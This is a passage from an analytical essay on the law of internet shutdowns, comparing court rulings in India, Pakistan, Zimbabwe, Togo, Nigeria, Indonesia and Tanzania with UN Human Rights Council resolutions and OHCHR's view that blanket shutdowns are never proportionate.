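Vyas also argued that blocking a few social media sites would have been enough. The judges replied that the choice of method should normally belong to the authority, and that cutting mobile access "may possibly be more effective" than blocking sites one by one. They also gave weight to the fact that broadband and Wi-Fi still worked, and said that a complete ban on internet access might call for different considerations.

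This is a very weak necessity test. Even the German test, which is generous to governments, asks whether a milder measure would have been equally effective. The Gujarat judges asked only whether officials could reasonably have thought the wider ban more effective, and required no evidence that it was. *The Anatomy of Internet Shutdowns*, a commentary by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University, Delhi, published by Legally India, calls the result a textbook example of overbreadth. It points out that the judges accepted that some social media sites did not need blocking, but never explained why banking apps had to stop too. They also overlooked people whose only connection was a phone. The commentary adds that a check of government websites during the ban found no copy of the order.

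India's Supreme Court dismissed Vyas's appeal on 11 February 2016, Krishnan (2016) reports in *Mobile Internet can be banned under S. 144 CrPC, says Supreme Court*. Vyas's lawyer had argued that the Telegraph Act, as the specific law on the subject, should displace the general one. The judges responded that the two powers could coexist, according to Bar and Bench's *Mobile internet can be banned under S. 144 CrPC*.

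The Gujarat approach is hard to reconcile with the 2020 Kashmir ruling, which requires officials to assess the alternatives and choose the least restrictive one. Yet Indian courts still uphold broad measures. Pham (2026), in *Indian court upholds temporary Telegram ban during medical exams*, reports that in June 2026 a court rejected Telegram's challenge to a temporary block on its app during national medical entrance exams, finding the block legal and proportionate. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, dates the Delhi High Court's decision to 19 June and considers it defensible on the wording of Section 69A, but objects that the judges supplied no limiting principle. The same objection applies to the 2015 ruling. If officials choose the method and judges do not check whether a narrower one would have worked, only a ban with no supporting material would clearly fail.

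### Pakistan's reversal

Pakistan's courts disagreed about whether the government must declare an emergency before it suspends mobile service. Under a December 2009 policy directive, law enforcement agencies could ask the regulator, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, to have operators switch off service in a given area. At 12:27 am on 28 March 2016, during a protest in Islamabad, the regulator emailed an instruction to block all mobile calls and data within 10 kilometres of a central square by 12:30 and "till further notice". At 6:24 am it asked for service to resume by 7:00.

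CM Pak, a mobile operator, challenged the government's suspensions of mobile service in the Islamabad High Court. The challengers argued that no law allowed the government to block service merely because it feared trouble. Justice Athar Minallah agreed on 26 February 2018. He held that the government could suspend mobile service on national security grounds only under section 54(3) of Pakistan's 1996 telecommunications act, which allows suspensions once the President has proclaimed an emergency.

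Two judges of the same court stayed the ruling soon afterwards, on 20 March, which allowed the government to suspend mobile phone service for the Pakistan Day parade three days later, according to Dawn's *IHC allows suspension of mobile phone service on March 23*.

The Supreme Court of Pakistan gave the final decision on 22 April 2020 in *M/o Information Technology and Telecommunications v. CM Pak (Pvt) Ltd*. Justice Umar Ata Bandial based the power to order suspensions on Section 8(2)(c) rather than Section 54(3). Section 8(2)(c) lets the government issue policy directives on "requirements of national security". He held that Section 54(3) deals with grave emergencies and may support long suspensions over large areas, while Section 8(2)(c) allows officials to act before a threat materialises, usually for one event, in one place and for a short time.

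Bandial had a practical reason for separating network suspensions from constitutional emergencies. A military parade or a religious procession may need protection for a day, but that does not justify an emergency, which can run for 60 days without the approval of both houses of parliament. Defenders of limited shutdowns can add that if the law allows suspensions only in an emergency, a government that wants to suspend service for an afternoon has a reason to declare one, which may also suspend fundamental rights.

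The rest of the judgment is weaker. Bandial said the only remaining question was whether the regulator had used its power reasonably, fairly and justly. He criticised the High Court for failing to examine the facts behind the March 2016 instruction, but his own brief examination relied on a newspaper report of damage by protesters, and he did not send the case back for a fuller inquiry. He also said the directive required agencies to specify how long a closure would last, but did not mention that the March instruction gave no end time. He held that, beyond these limits, the superior courts should not interfere with decisions under the directive. He also held that CM Pak should have complained to the government first, and called its decision to go straight to court "pre-mature and vexatious".

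Tahir (2020) argues in *Supreme Court of Pakistan grants federal government the power to arbitrarily restrict* that Section 8(1) allows only directives consistent with the rest of the act, so the government may suspend service only on the grounds in Section 54. She also objects that the constitution's definition of "security of Pakistan" excludes public safety as such, and that the Supreme Court never mentioned the treaty requirement that restrictions on expression be necessary and proportionate.

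Her reading of the statute is more convincing, because Section 8(2)(c) does not mention suspending anything, while Section 54(3) does and attaches a condition. But even if Bandial's interpretation is right, he required few safeguards. His order does not oblige the government to publish its instructions, keep within a maximum duration or submit to review.

### India's safeguards after 2020

In January 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled out indefinite internet suspensions but set no maximum length. On 10 November the government went further, on paper, by amending the Suspension Rules so that no order could remain in force for more than 15 days (ThePrint, 2020). By comparison, a magistrate's order under Section 144 could last two months, and the state government could extend it by up to six more.

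Parliament then gave the power a new basis in the Telecommunications Act 2023, whose text appears in The Gazette of India (2024). Section 20(2)(b) keeps the two conditions of the old Telegraph Act, including the loose phrase "necessary or expedient". The government may suspend services to "any person or class of persons", so officials can order a shutdown narrower than a whole district. Section 20(4) leaves the duration and procedure to rules the government writes. These provisions took effect on 26 June 2024, according to The Free Press Journal's *Government Can Take Control Of All Telecom Networks In Times Of Emergency* (2024).

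The new rules followed on 22 November 2024, in the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*.

| Subject | What the 2024 Rules require | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, rule 3(1) | The central or state home secretary issues the order. In unavoidable circumstances an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank may do so, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. | Approval by anyone outside the executive |
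| Reasons, rules 3(1) and 3(2)(a) | The order states its reasons clearly and in writing. | A duty to disclose the supporting evidence |
| Alternatives, rule 3(4) | The authority must first have considered that no other reasonable means would achieve the purpose. | A duty to record which alternatives it considered |
| Scope, rule 3(2)(b) | The order covers a clearly defined area and type of service, and goes no further than its reasons. | An exemption for hospitals, payments or emergency calls |
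| Publication, rule 3(2) | The government publishes the order. | A deadline or a place for publication |
| Duration, rule 3(2)(b) | The order specifies a period of no more than 15 days. | A limit on successive orders |
| Delivery, rule 4 | A police officer of at least superintendent rank sends the order to a designated officer at the operator. | Notice to the public before the cut |
| Review, rules 3(3) and 5 | The Review Committee receives the order within 24 hours, meets within five days of its issue, and may set it aside. | Independent members, a hearing for those affected, publication of the findings, and a second review |

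Several of these requirements are improvements. The written rules now require publication, which previously rested on the Supreme Court's interpretation. The committee has five days instead of five working days, and it can expressly set an order aside, whereas the 2017 Rules only required it to record its findings. Rule 3(4) requires officials to consider alternatives before they sign. But it does not define how effective an alternative must be to count as "reasonable means", a question the Kashmir judgment also left unsettled.

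The 2024 Rules limit a shutdown order to 15 days but do not stop a home secretary from issuing another when it expires. Each new order needs its own reasons and its own review. The Rules provide for only one committee meeting per order and leave out the repeated reviews that the Supreme Court required in 2020. A petitioner could argue that the court's requirement still applies, and the government could reply that the 2024 Rules replaced it.

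The central government can also suspend networks outside the 2024 Rules, which apply to suspensions under Section 20(2)(b). Section 21(f) of the same act allows it to suspend any telecom network during a war, or to protect national security or relations with other countries. The Rules' 15-day limit and Review Committee do not apply to that power.

### The executive as its own reviewer

The main objection to this system is that the executive runs every safeguard. The home secretary decides whether public safety requires a shutdown, whether a milder measure would work and when to publish the order. The Review Committee, whose membership has not changed since 2017, consists of three senior officials of the same government. To find a shutdown unlawful, they would have to tell that to the home secretary, a close colleague, and often to the ministers they all serve. The committee does not have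 to hear from anyone who lost service.

The case for deference does not justify keeping outsiders off the committee that meets up to five days after the first order. Officials may well need to act within minutes, but the Rules already allow for that through the emergency order, and a retired judge on the committee would not delay the first order. Secrecy is a better reason to exclude outsiders, though a judge can read intelligence reports in private.

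Defenders reply that anyone affected can challenge an order in a High Court, where the judges are independent of the home secretary. Some judges have intervened. In September 2026 the High Court in Pakistan-administered Kashmir gave the government ten days to restore internet service, as Dunya News' *AJK High Court orders govt to restore internet services in 10 days* (2026) reports. The service had been off since 5 June.

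Courts have more trouble with short shutdowns. In July 2026 India's home ministry issued six orders in seven days suspending mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi. The Software Freedom Law Centre, a legal services organisation, asked the Delhi High Court to quash them. Jha reports in *PIL before Delhi High Court challenges internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar* that, according to the petition, the orders merely repeated the statutory phrases and officials had not considered ordinary policing or crowd control. The petition also alleges that an under-secretary signed the orders, although the Rules require at least a joint secretary. When the Centre's lawyer asked for an urgent hearing, the petition was still not on the court's list because of formatting problems.

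The judges never ruled on any of this. The protest ended that weekend, service returned, and the organisation withdrew its petition on Monday 27 July, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026). The withdrawal was a loss even though users were back online, because the court could have decided the question about the signature without secret intelligence, and the answer would have mattered for later orders.

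A court can still decide a case after the restriction has ended, as the Gujarat High Court did in 2015. The same court applied stricter review in *Navdeep Mathur v. State of Gujarat* (2025). From 2016 onwards, the authorities in Ahmedabad had repeatedly issued Section 144 orders restricting public gatherings, as Verdictum recounts. The state argued that the orders had expired and left nothing to decide, but the court quashed them for violating fundamental rights. However, the case had been pending since 2019, and the court did not deliver its judgment until 4 December 2025.

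## The case that blanket shutdowns are never proportionate

UN human rights experts, the UN human rights office and many campaign groups believe that no safeguards could make a blanket shutdown lawful. They argue that even with a signed order, a review committee and a 15-day limit, a shutdown still cuts off everyone in an area to reach a few people.

This position is older than most of the case law. In June 2011, four freedom of expression experts representing the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued a joint declaration. They wrote that cutting off the internet for a whole population or a segment of the public "can never be justified", even on grounds of public order or national security, and that the same applied to deliberate slowdowns. In a May 2015 declaration on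 conflict situations, the experts then holding those four posts rejected communications "kill switches", which shut down entire parts of a network, just as absolutely.

Several UN special rapporteurs, independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, have since agreed. OHCHR lists three rapporteurs on freedom of expression who concluded that Article 19(3) of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights cannot justify shutdowns. The rapporteur on peaceful assembly called shutdowns a clear violation of international law in any circumstances, and in a later report to the UN Human Rights Council (2021) he aimed to propose "a path forward to end this practice".

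Campaign groups have made the same argument. ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation, told the Council in *HRC44* that shutdowns are "de facto, a disproportionate infringement" on assembly and expression. Access Now has backed a recommendation that states prohibit shutdowns by law.

### What the Human Rights Council has condemned

The Human Rights Council has been more cautious than its experts. It first condemned deliberate disruption of the internet in resolution 32/13, *The promotion, protection and enjoyment of human rights on the Internet* (2016), and revised the wording in resolutions 38/7 (2018), 47/16 (2021) and 57/29 (2024) on the same subject. It also dealt with shutdowns in resolution 44/12, *Freedom of opinion and expression* (2020), and resolution 56/10, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of peaceful protests* (2024).

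| Resolution | Vote | What the Council opposed | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/13 (July 2016) | None | Measures to "intentionally prevent or disrupt" access to online information | "in violation of international human rights law" |
| 38/7 (July 2018) | None | Measures that "prevent or disrupt" a person's ability to seek, receive or share information online | The same |
| 44/12 (July 2020) | None | "Internet shutdowns" | "intentionally and arbitrarily" |
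| 47/16 (July 2021) | 43 to 0, with 4 abstentions | Measures "including Internet shutdowns and online censorship" | Both of the phrases above |
| 56/10 (July 2024), paragraph 25 | None | "ordering blanket Internet shutdowns" | None |
| 57/29 (October 2024), paragraph 9 of the draft | None | "other measures" that disrupt connectivity, "including Internet shutdowns" | None in that phrase, but "intentionally and arbitrarily" in the preamble |

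In 2016 the Council condemned only disruption that violates human rights law, without specifying which disruption does. A government that considers its own shutdowns necessary and proportionate could support that condemnation without contradicting itself. OHCHR's statement that the Council has "unequivocally and strongly condemned Internet shutdowns" since 2016 therefore overstates the 2016 resolution, which also does not contain the word "shutdown".

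The 2018 wording is slightly broader, because the operative paragraph no longer requires the disruption to be intentional. But the Council also added a preamble about terrorists' growing use of communications technology. It called the prevention of terrorism "a public interest of great importance" and insisted that counter-terrorism measures comply with international law. Both a government defending a shutdown on security grounds and its critics could therefore quote that passage.

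In 2020 the Council condemned shutdowns by name, but only their use to "intentionally and arbitrarily" disrupt access. In human rights law, "arbitrary" usually covers unreasonable or disproportionate measures as well as those without a legal basis. If the Council used the word in that sense, a judge would have to apply the proportionality test to decide whether it had condemned a particular shutdown.

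Paragraph 11 of the 2021 resolution is ambiguous. The Council condemned "measures in violation of international human rights law" that disrupt access to information, "including Internet shutdowns". Campaigners can argue that the Council meant shutdowns always violate the law, while a government can reply that it condemned only shutdowns that violate the law.

The government's reading is more convincing. The preamble again contains the word "arbitrarily", which would be unnecessary if every shutdown were unlawful. India, Russia and Pakistan also voted in favour, and they are unlikely to have meant to declare all their own shutdowns illegal. India's long shutdown in Kashmir had ended five months before the vote.

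The best evidence for an absolute rule comes from the resolutions on protests. The Council adopted resolution 44/20, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of peaceful protests* (2020), without a vote. ECNL, a civil society law centre that had suggested wording to the drafters, summarises two requests to states in *UN Human Rights Council 44th Session adopts two key resolutions* (2020). One was to refrain from shutdown measures "when in violation of international human rights law". The other was not to order blanket shutdowns around protests or key political moments, and it had no such condition. In 2024 the Council extended this unconditional request to blanket shutdowns generally by inserting the word "including" before "around protests".

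The unconditional paragraph is better read as a strong political request than as a finding that every blanket shutdown is illegal. The drafters may well have left out the condition deliberately, since they included it in another paragraph. But the unconditional paragraph also asks states not to block websites and platforms. Read literally, it would forbid states from blocking even sites that distribute images of child abuse, which the Council can hardly have intended. Elsewhere in the 2024 resolution, the Council wrote only that shutdowns and similar measures "may be incompatible" with human rights law.

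The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 57/29 without a vote on 11 October 2024. The draft condemned unlawful disruption "as well as other measures" that cut people off from meaningful connectivity, and it listed shutdowns among those measures. Read literally, this covers shutdowns that break no law. But the preamble still refers to intentional and arbitrary disruption, so a government could argue that the Council had not changed its position.

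### Who objected, and what a resolution can do

Some news reports in 2016 claimed that India, South Africa and other democracies had voted against the clause on disruption. APC, a network of digital rights groups that had campaigned for the resolution, corrected them. China and Russia had proposed four amendments, none of them aimed at that clause:

| Subject of the amendment | Result |
|---|---|
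| Adding a reference to child sexual exploitation | Withdrawn after the sponsors revised their text |
| Deleting the statement that free expression applies "regardless of frontiers" and in any medium | Failed, 17 to 25, with 5 abstentions |
| Deleting references to a "human rights based approach" to internet access | Failed, 15 to 23, with 9 abstentions |
| Adding language on online hate speech | Failed, 18 to 24, with 5 abstentions |

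India and South Africa supported the two amendments that would have deleted text, which may explain the confusion. China then dissociated itself from two paragraphs on the human rights-based approach. No state recorded an objection to the clause on disruption, probably because the reference to violations of human rights law left each government free to defend its own shutdowns.

The 2021 resolution had 70 co-sponsors from all regions, according to ARTICLE 19's *UN* (2021), but the Council adopted it by vote rather than by consensus. No state voted against it, though China, Cameroon, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained. Cameroon's authorities had earlier kept the country's English-speaking regions offline for months.

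In April 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted another text that addresses shutdowns, a resolution on human rights defenders led by Norway. ARTICLE 19 (2025) welcomed its commitments on shutdowns and other subjects. The preamble to the draft, *Resolution on human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025), emphasises the importance of connectivity for critical services during protests, elections, armed conflict and foreign occupation. Governments most often order shutdowns in those situations.

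At its session of June and July 2026, the Council adopted another resolution on freedom of opinion and expression, number 62/11. In its *HRC62 End session statement* (2026), ILGA, an international federation of LGBTI groups, welcomes the resolution's new language on shutdowns. Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026) quotes a passage that again invokes lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, so the Council evidently still relies on the ordinary test. According to GANHRI's *62nd session of the Human Rights Council*, the Council also asked OHCHR to study emerging threats to free expression.

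These resolutions are recommendations, so a government that ignores one breaks no legal duty unless the Covenant already imposed it. Global Partners Digital's *Some thoughts on the updated UN resolution on human rights* (2018) argues that such resolutions still influence national policymakers and the standards of other international bodies. Judges can also cite them as evidence of how states understand the Covenant, but this evidence is limited because governments reached consensus by leaving open the question that most divides them.

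### Texts that go further

The UN Human Rights Committee's general comments carry more weight than the Council's resolutions because the Committee interprets the treaty itself. Its 2011 comment on expression rejects generic bans on particular sites and systems. If a ban on one site can be too generic, a ban on every site presumably is too, although the Committee did not discuss complete shutdowns in that comment.

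The Committee was more direct in *General comment No. 37*, its 2020 comment on peaceful assembly. It said states must not block or hinder internet connectivity in connection with peaceful assemblies, even if the cut is limited to a particular place or technology. It also held that a government cannot invoke national security when its own suppression of human rights caused security to deteriorate. The rule on connectivity is close to absolute, but it covers only peaceful assemblies, so it does not settle whether a government may cut access in response to a violent mob, an exam or a war.

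The African Commission, which monitors the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted a broader rule in its 2019 declaration on free expression. Principle 38(2) forbids states from engaging in or condoning "any disruption" of internet access for an entire population or segments of the public. The lack of an exception seems deliberate, because principle 38(1) allows states to block and filter content where human rights law justifies it. Principle 38(2) would also cover an order that stops only mobile data, since people who rely on their phones for access are a segment of the public.

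In March 2024 the Commission adopted a resolution calling on states not to cut the internet or disrupt digital platforms before, during or after elections. Like the Declaration, the resolution does not bind governments, but the Charter it interprets does. Courts have cited some of these UN and African texts when ruling on shutdowns.

OHCHR's 2022 report contains the fullest statement of the position. The office holds that a blanket shutdown "can never be justified". It accepts that a government may block a single online communications service under human rights law, but only in the most exceptional circumstances, as a last resort, when no other means would be effective.

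The office then lists six conditions for states that order shutdowns anyway:

1. A clear and publicly available law authorises the shutdown.
2. It is necessary for a legitimate aim.
3. It is proportionate, uses the least intrusive means, and is as narrow as possible in duration, area and services affected.
4. A court or another independent body authorises it beforehand.
5. The authorities tell the public and the operators in advance what they will cut, for how long and on what legal basis.
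6. People who lose service can seek redress promptly, and a court can still declare the shutdown unlawful after it has ended.

OHCHR can forbid blanket shutdowns and still set conditions for ordering shutdowns because it uses "shutdown" broadly enough to include blocking one messaging service, and the conditions make sense for orders of that kind. They are also a fallback for governments that ignore the ban. India's 2024 Suspension Rules fall short of these conditions, since the home secretary can order a shutdown without independent approval and without warning the public first.

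Some governments point to a different treaty, the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Articles 34 and 35 allow member states to stop communications that endanger their security and to suspend international service. OHCHR replies that states must still respect their human rights obligations when they use these powers. This is surely right, because a power under one treaty does not cancel a duty under another. Still, the office proposes that states consider revising the two articles, and the rapporteur on assembly has asked the ITU to state that the articles never authorise a shutdown. Both proposals suggest that the present wording gives governments some support for their argument.

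### The argument step by step

Campaigners often put the argument in one sentence: a blanket shutdown affects everyone, so it cannot be the narrowest measure. That is too quick. The necessity test compares a measure with the alternatives actually available, and a very broad measure can still be the narrowest one that works. A complete version of the argument needs more steps:

1. A restriction on expression is lawful only if no less intrusive measure would achieve its aim and if the benefit outweighs the harm.
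2. A blanket shutdown stops all online communication in an area, nearly all of which has nothing to do with the threat.
3. For almost any real threat, a narrower measure would work, such as arresting the organisers, blocking one service or sending more police.
4. Where no narrower measure would work, the harm of cutting everyone off still outweighs the benefit.
5. So no blanket shutdown is lawful.

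People disagree mainly about the third and fourth steps, which depend on facts. An official can accept the legal test and the breadth of the harm but still insist that no milder measure will stop the killing that night.

OHCHR's best evidence is about the harm shutdowns cause. Doctors lose contact with patients, and people under attack cannot call for help or warn others. The office cites a World Bank estimate that shutdowns cost Myanmar's economy nearly $2.8 billion between February and December 2021. Aid workers in Somalia reported that shutdowns had disrupted their monitoring of deliveries. The harm increases as hospitals, schools and shops rely more heavily on the network, so a shutdown that was barely tolerable ten years ago may no longer be.

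The evidence on benefits is weaker. OHCHR notes that violence spiked after many shutdowns that governments had justified on public safety or national security grounds, and infers that such shutdowns often fail. The inference is shaky because governments tend to cut the internet when they expect violence. Some of that violence would have happened anyway, and some of it might have been worse without the shutdown.

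Better evidence could still show only that blanket shutdowns nearly always fail the test. Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in OHCHR's press release that the costs "virtually always exceed any hoped for benefit". The facts in the report support her wording, which is more careful than her office's "never".

Advocates could also argue that blanket shutdowns are never proportionate because OHCHR requires a restriction to leave the essence of a right intact, whatever the benefit. If people now speak, organise and read the news mostly online, cutting off all internet access arguably destroys the essence of free expression while the shutdown lasts. On this view, a judge does not have to weigh the shutdown's benefits against its harms. But people without internet can still talk, print leaflets and listen to the radio. The argument is strong for a shutdown of several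 months across a region, but not for one lasting an hour in a few streets.

### A network that triggers bombs

If the police learned that someone had planted bombs in a city and planned to set them off by mobile phone, defenders of shutdowns would say that cutting the network was plainly proportionate.

Opponents can reply that the case does not call for a blanket shutdown. The police could stop mobile service around the likely targets for an hour and leave fixed connections running. Even that might not work, because a phone's alarm can set off a bomb without any network, as happened in the Madrid train bombings of 2004. A cut would also stop the police from warning people by phone to stay away and the injured from calling an ambulance.

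These are good replies to the simple version of the case, but the case also exposes a weakness in OHCHR's conditions. If officials announce in advance that mobile service will stop at noon, the bomber can act at 11:59. A duty judge could approve an order within minutes, but public notice would have to come afterwards, which the six conditions do not allow for.

In a harder case, the bombs are connected to the internet through many kinds of link, nobody knows where they are, and the police have reliable information that the signal will come within two hours. No narrower measure would reach all of them. A two-hour blackout that would probably save hundreds of lives is hard to call disproportionate, even after allowing for the people it would endanger.

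A defender of an absolute rule could accept this result and compare the rule to the ban on torture, which holds even when torture might save lives. But the Covenant allows states to derogate from freedom of expression and not from the ban on torture, so under it an emergency might justify even a very severe restriction.

A better defence is that a law banning all blanket shutdowns might lead to fewer wrongful ones than a law that allows them in extreme cases, even if the ban were wrong in the case of the networked bombs. Officials with that power will be tempted to describe ordinary cases as extreme, and judges usually find out too late. Under a ban, an official who ordered a shutdown to prevent a massacre would have to defend that choice in court, where a judge could consider the circumstances when setting the penalty.

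This defence holds even if some blanket shutdowns would pass the proportionality test, provided that officials make more mistakes with an exception than without one. That seems likely given how often governments have invoked security during opposition protests. But a ban helps only where officials obey the law, and some of the governments responsible for the longest shutdowns would probably ignore it. The ban also needs a precise definition of a blanket shutdown. Otherwise a government could allow access to a short list of approved websites, as the authorities in Kashmir did in January 2020, and claim that the ban did not apply.

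## Courts that first ask who had the power to order a shutdown

Supporters of safeguards and supporters of a total ban disagree about how to weigh a threat against the harm of a shutdown. A third view is that judges should decide whether a law gave the official the power to order the shutdown before they weigh anything. If no law did, the shutdown was unlawful, however serious the threat. Since 2019, courts in Africa and Indonesia have decided a series of cases largely on this basis.

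This is the legality part of the three-part test, treated as a condition that the government must meet before it can defend the order on any other ground. An order can fail it in at least four ways:

1. No law provides for shutdowns at all.
2. A law does, but it gives the power to a different official.
3. The official has a real power, but it covers something narrower, such as removing individual posts.
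4. The power appears in a decree that the government had no authority to issue.

### What judges gain from asking it first

A judge can usually decide who had the power to order a shutdown by reading the order and the statute, without estimating how many people would have died if the network had stayed on or finding out whether engineers could have blocked one app instead. Secret evidence does little to help the government, since an intelligence report about a planned riot cannot show that a minister had a statutory power. The judge also avoids telling the government in the middle of a crisis that it has misjudged the danger.

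Asking about legal authority first also makes sense in principle, because proportionality tests how someone used a power and so presupposes that they had it. If any official could cut off a city's internet and justify it afterwards by the results, there would be little point in requiring a law that says who may do so and when. *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026), by CIPESA, a group that works on internet policy in Africa, lists three questions that recur in the continent's shutdown cases: first legal authority, then the rights affected, and finally necessity and proportionality.

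In the Kashmir case, the Indian Supreme Court left open whether the police officers who signed four of the orders had the power to do so.

### The wrong minister in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's operators cut all internet service on 15 January 2019, the second day of a national stay-away called by the trade unions amid protests over fuel prices. Econet, the largest operator, told its subscribers that it was obeying a warrant from the Minister of State for National Security under the Interception of Communications Act. The next day, Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and the local chapter of the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) asked the High Court to suspend the warrant.

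Kubatana's *The Internet Shutdown* (2019) sets out their main arguments. Section 6 of the act allows communications to be intercepted, not stopped. If it did allow a shutdown, it would violate the constitutional rights to free expression and equal treatment. The wrong person had also signed the directive, because the act gives the power to whichever minister the President has put in charge of it, and in October 2018 the President had kept that responsibility for himself. The government admitted that the Minister of State had issued the directive and that the President had kept responsibility for the act, but maintained that the act and the unrest justified the shutdown.

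At the hearing on 21 January, the applicants' lawyer asked Justice Owen Tagu to decide the case solely on who had signed the directives. The government had no answer, and he ruled without hearing argument on anything else. MISA Zimbabwe's *High Court sets aside internet shutdown directives* (2019) reports that he held the minister had no authority to issue any directive under the act. He suspended the directives immediately, ordered every operator to resume full service, and gave the government ten days to argue against a final order. The ruling came six days after the shutdown began.

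The applicants gave up the chance of a broader ruling to get a faster one. Kuda Hove, one of their lawyers, told Verbruggen (2020), in *Litigators target national internet shutdowns*, that the team expected a decision based on freedom of expression to take up to ten years. He was still disappointed, because the ruling was too specific to use against later shutdowns. In Global Voices' *What do Zimbabwe's internet disruptions say about the state of digital rights* (2019), Solomon Kembo, president of the Internet Society's Zimbabwe chapter, predicted that the government might order the next blanket shutdown through the "correct" office. According to Kubatana, officials were already saying that the act allowed this.

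The argument about interception would probably have made a better precedent, because a ruling on it would have bound the President as well as his minister. It is also a question of how to read a statute, so it needs no security evidence. But the government contested that argument and could not contest the one about the signature. With the whole country offline, the lawyers understandably chose the argument they were certain to win.

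### No law at all in Togo and Nigeria

The Court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) hears human rights complaints against member states. Its first major shutdown case came from Togo, where the government cut the internet from 5 to 10 September 2017 and again from 19 to 21 September, according to Digital Watch's *ECOWAS*, during protests about presidential term limits. Seven Togolese organisations and a journalist brought the complaint, and the court decided it in *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* on 25 June 2020.

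Togo argued that the protests could have turned into a civil war. In paragraph 45 of the judgment, quoted in GroJIL's *Public International Law and Internet Shutdowns* (2020), the judges wrote that this argument "has merit" and that other countries recognise national security as a valid reason to limit some rights. Togo lost because no national law authorised the shutdown, so the court found a violation of Article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which protects expression. Access Now's *ECOWAS Togo court decision* slightly overstates the ruling when it says the court found the security arguments unpersuasive. The judges accepted that such a danger could justify a restriction, and once they found no legal basis for the shutdown, they did not need to decide how close Togo had come to civil war.

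The Charter does not mention the internet, so the court also had to explain why cutting it off interfered with a protected right. It called internet access a "derivative" right, one that people need to exercise their freedom of expression. Daka (2021) concludes from this, in *Internet Access as a Derivative Component of the Freedom of Expression*, that any interference with access needs a law that specifies the grounds for it.

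The ECOWAS Court (2024) ordered Togo to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs, about $3,400 at the time. That is a small sum for a government, and the award covered only eight applicants, although millions of people had lost service. Media Defence, which helped represent the applicants, reports in *Landmark Judgment* that the court also ordered Togo not to shut down the internet again and to adopt a legal framework that protects free expression. Togo's authorities restricted access again in 2025.

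Nigeria's government suspended Twitter in June 2021, days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari, and lifted the suspension in January 2022. In July 2022, the ECOWAS Court ruled that the suspension had violated freedom of expression, access to information and media freedom. It told Nigeria to align its policies with those rights and not to repeat the ban. CIPESA describes the court's conclusion as similar to the one in Togo's case.

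The Nigerian ruling extended the derivative right to a single platform, which matters because governments often defend a platform ban by pointing out that people can use other apps. If access to Twitter is itself protected, the government needs a law before it can block Twitter, even if Facebook still works. The availability of Facebook might still be relevant later, when a judge considers how much harm the ban did.

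### Content powers in Indonesia and Tanzania

Some governments cite a law that was written for a narrower purpose. In August 2019 Indonesia's government slowed and then cut mobile data in Papua and West Papua during protests against racism. On 3 June 2020 the Jakarta State Administrative Court held that the shutdowns had violated Indonesian law, as Access Now reports. The government had relied on its power to block unlawful material online, but the judges read that power as covering only the material, not internet access as a whole. The ruling came more than nine months after the cut, long after service had returned, so the main remedy was the declaration that the shutdowns were unlawful.

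Tanzania's High Court reached a similar result in November 2026, in a case about X, formerly Twitter. In May 2025 hackers took over X accounts belonging to the Tanzanian police and posted false information, some of it about President Samia Suluhu Hassan, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanie* (2026). Users began to have trouble reaching X on 20 May. The government made no official statement until 4 June, when the information minister blamed X's failure to follow national rules on online content, particularly explicit material, according to International IDEA's *Tanzania* (2025).

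On 30 January 2026, two human rights activists, Tito Magoti and Kumbusho Kagine, filed a constitutional petition against Tanzania's ban on X. *Tito Elia Magoti & Kumbusho Dawson Kagine v. Minister for Communications*, by the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, which supported their case, summarises both sides. The petitioners said that the ban had no valid legal basis and punished millions of users for the content of a few. The government replied that the ban was a last resort, because X had refused to filter pornography and other prohibited material, and that Tanzanians could still use Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp.

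On 24 November three judges ruled for the petitioners. They found violations of several constitutional provisions, including Article 18, which protects the right to seek and share information, according to Magoma (2026) in *Tanzania High Court Says Government Had No Legal Authority To Block X*. Their main reason was that the government had not shown that any existing law allowed it to block a whole platform. The online content rules let regulators remove or block particular unlawful posts, but the judges refused to extend this power to a platform that people use for both lawful and prohibited material, according to Channel Africa's *Tanzania High Court rules X ban unconstitutional*.

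The court ordered the authorities to "immediately remove any restrictions, blocks, bandwidth throttling, or other technical or administrative measures" against X. Naming throttling was sensible, because a government could otherwise unblock the platform but make it too slow to use. The order came eighteen months after the ban began and almost ten months after the petition. By 1 December X was accessible again, although some users still reported difficulties.

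The court could therefore reject the government's best arguments without deciding whether they were true. Even if X had refused to cooperate and the ban was a last resort, those facts would not have created a power to impose it.

The judges also left the content rules standing, which made the case easier to win. Four Tanzanian organisations had directly challenged similar rules in a 2020 case at the East African Court of Justice, a regional court. They lost in March 2026 and decided to appeal, according to Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Tanzanian CSOs appeal East African Court ruling on online content regulations* (2026). The two results are compatible because a valid rule about posts need not authorise a ban on the platform that carries them. But Tanzania's government could now try to rewrite its rules to cover whole platforms. That would raise the question of whether it could do so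 without parliament, and Mozambique's Constitutional Council had answered a similar question four months earlier.

### A decree struck down before anyone used it

The case before Mozambique's Constitutional Council, the country's highest authority on constitutional matters, concerned a set of powers as written, whereas most shutdown cases begin when people lose their connection.

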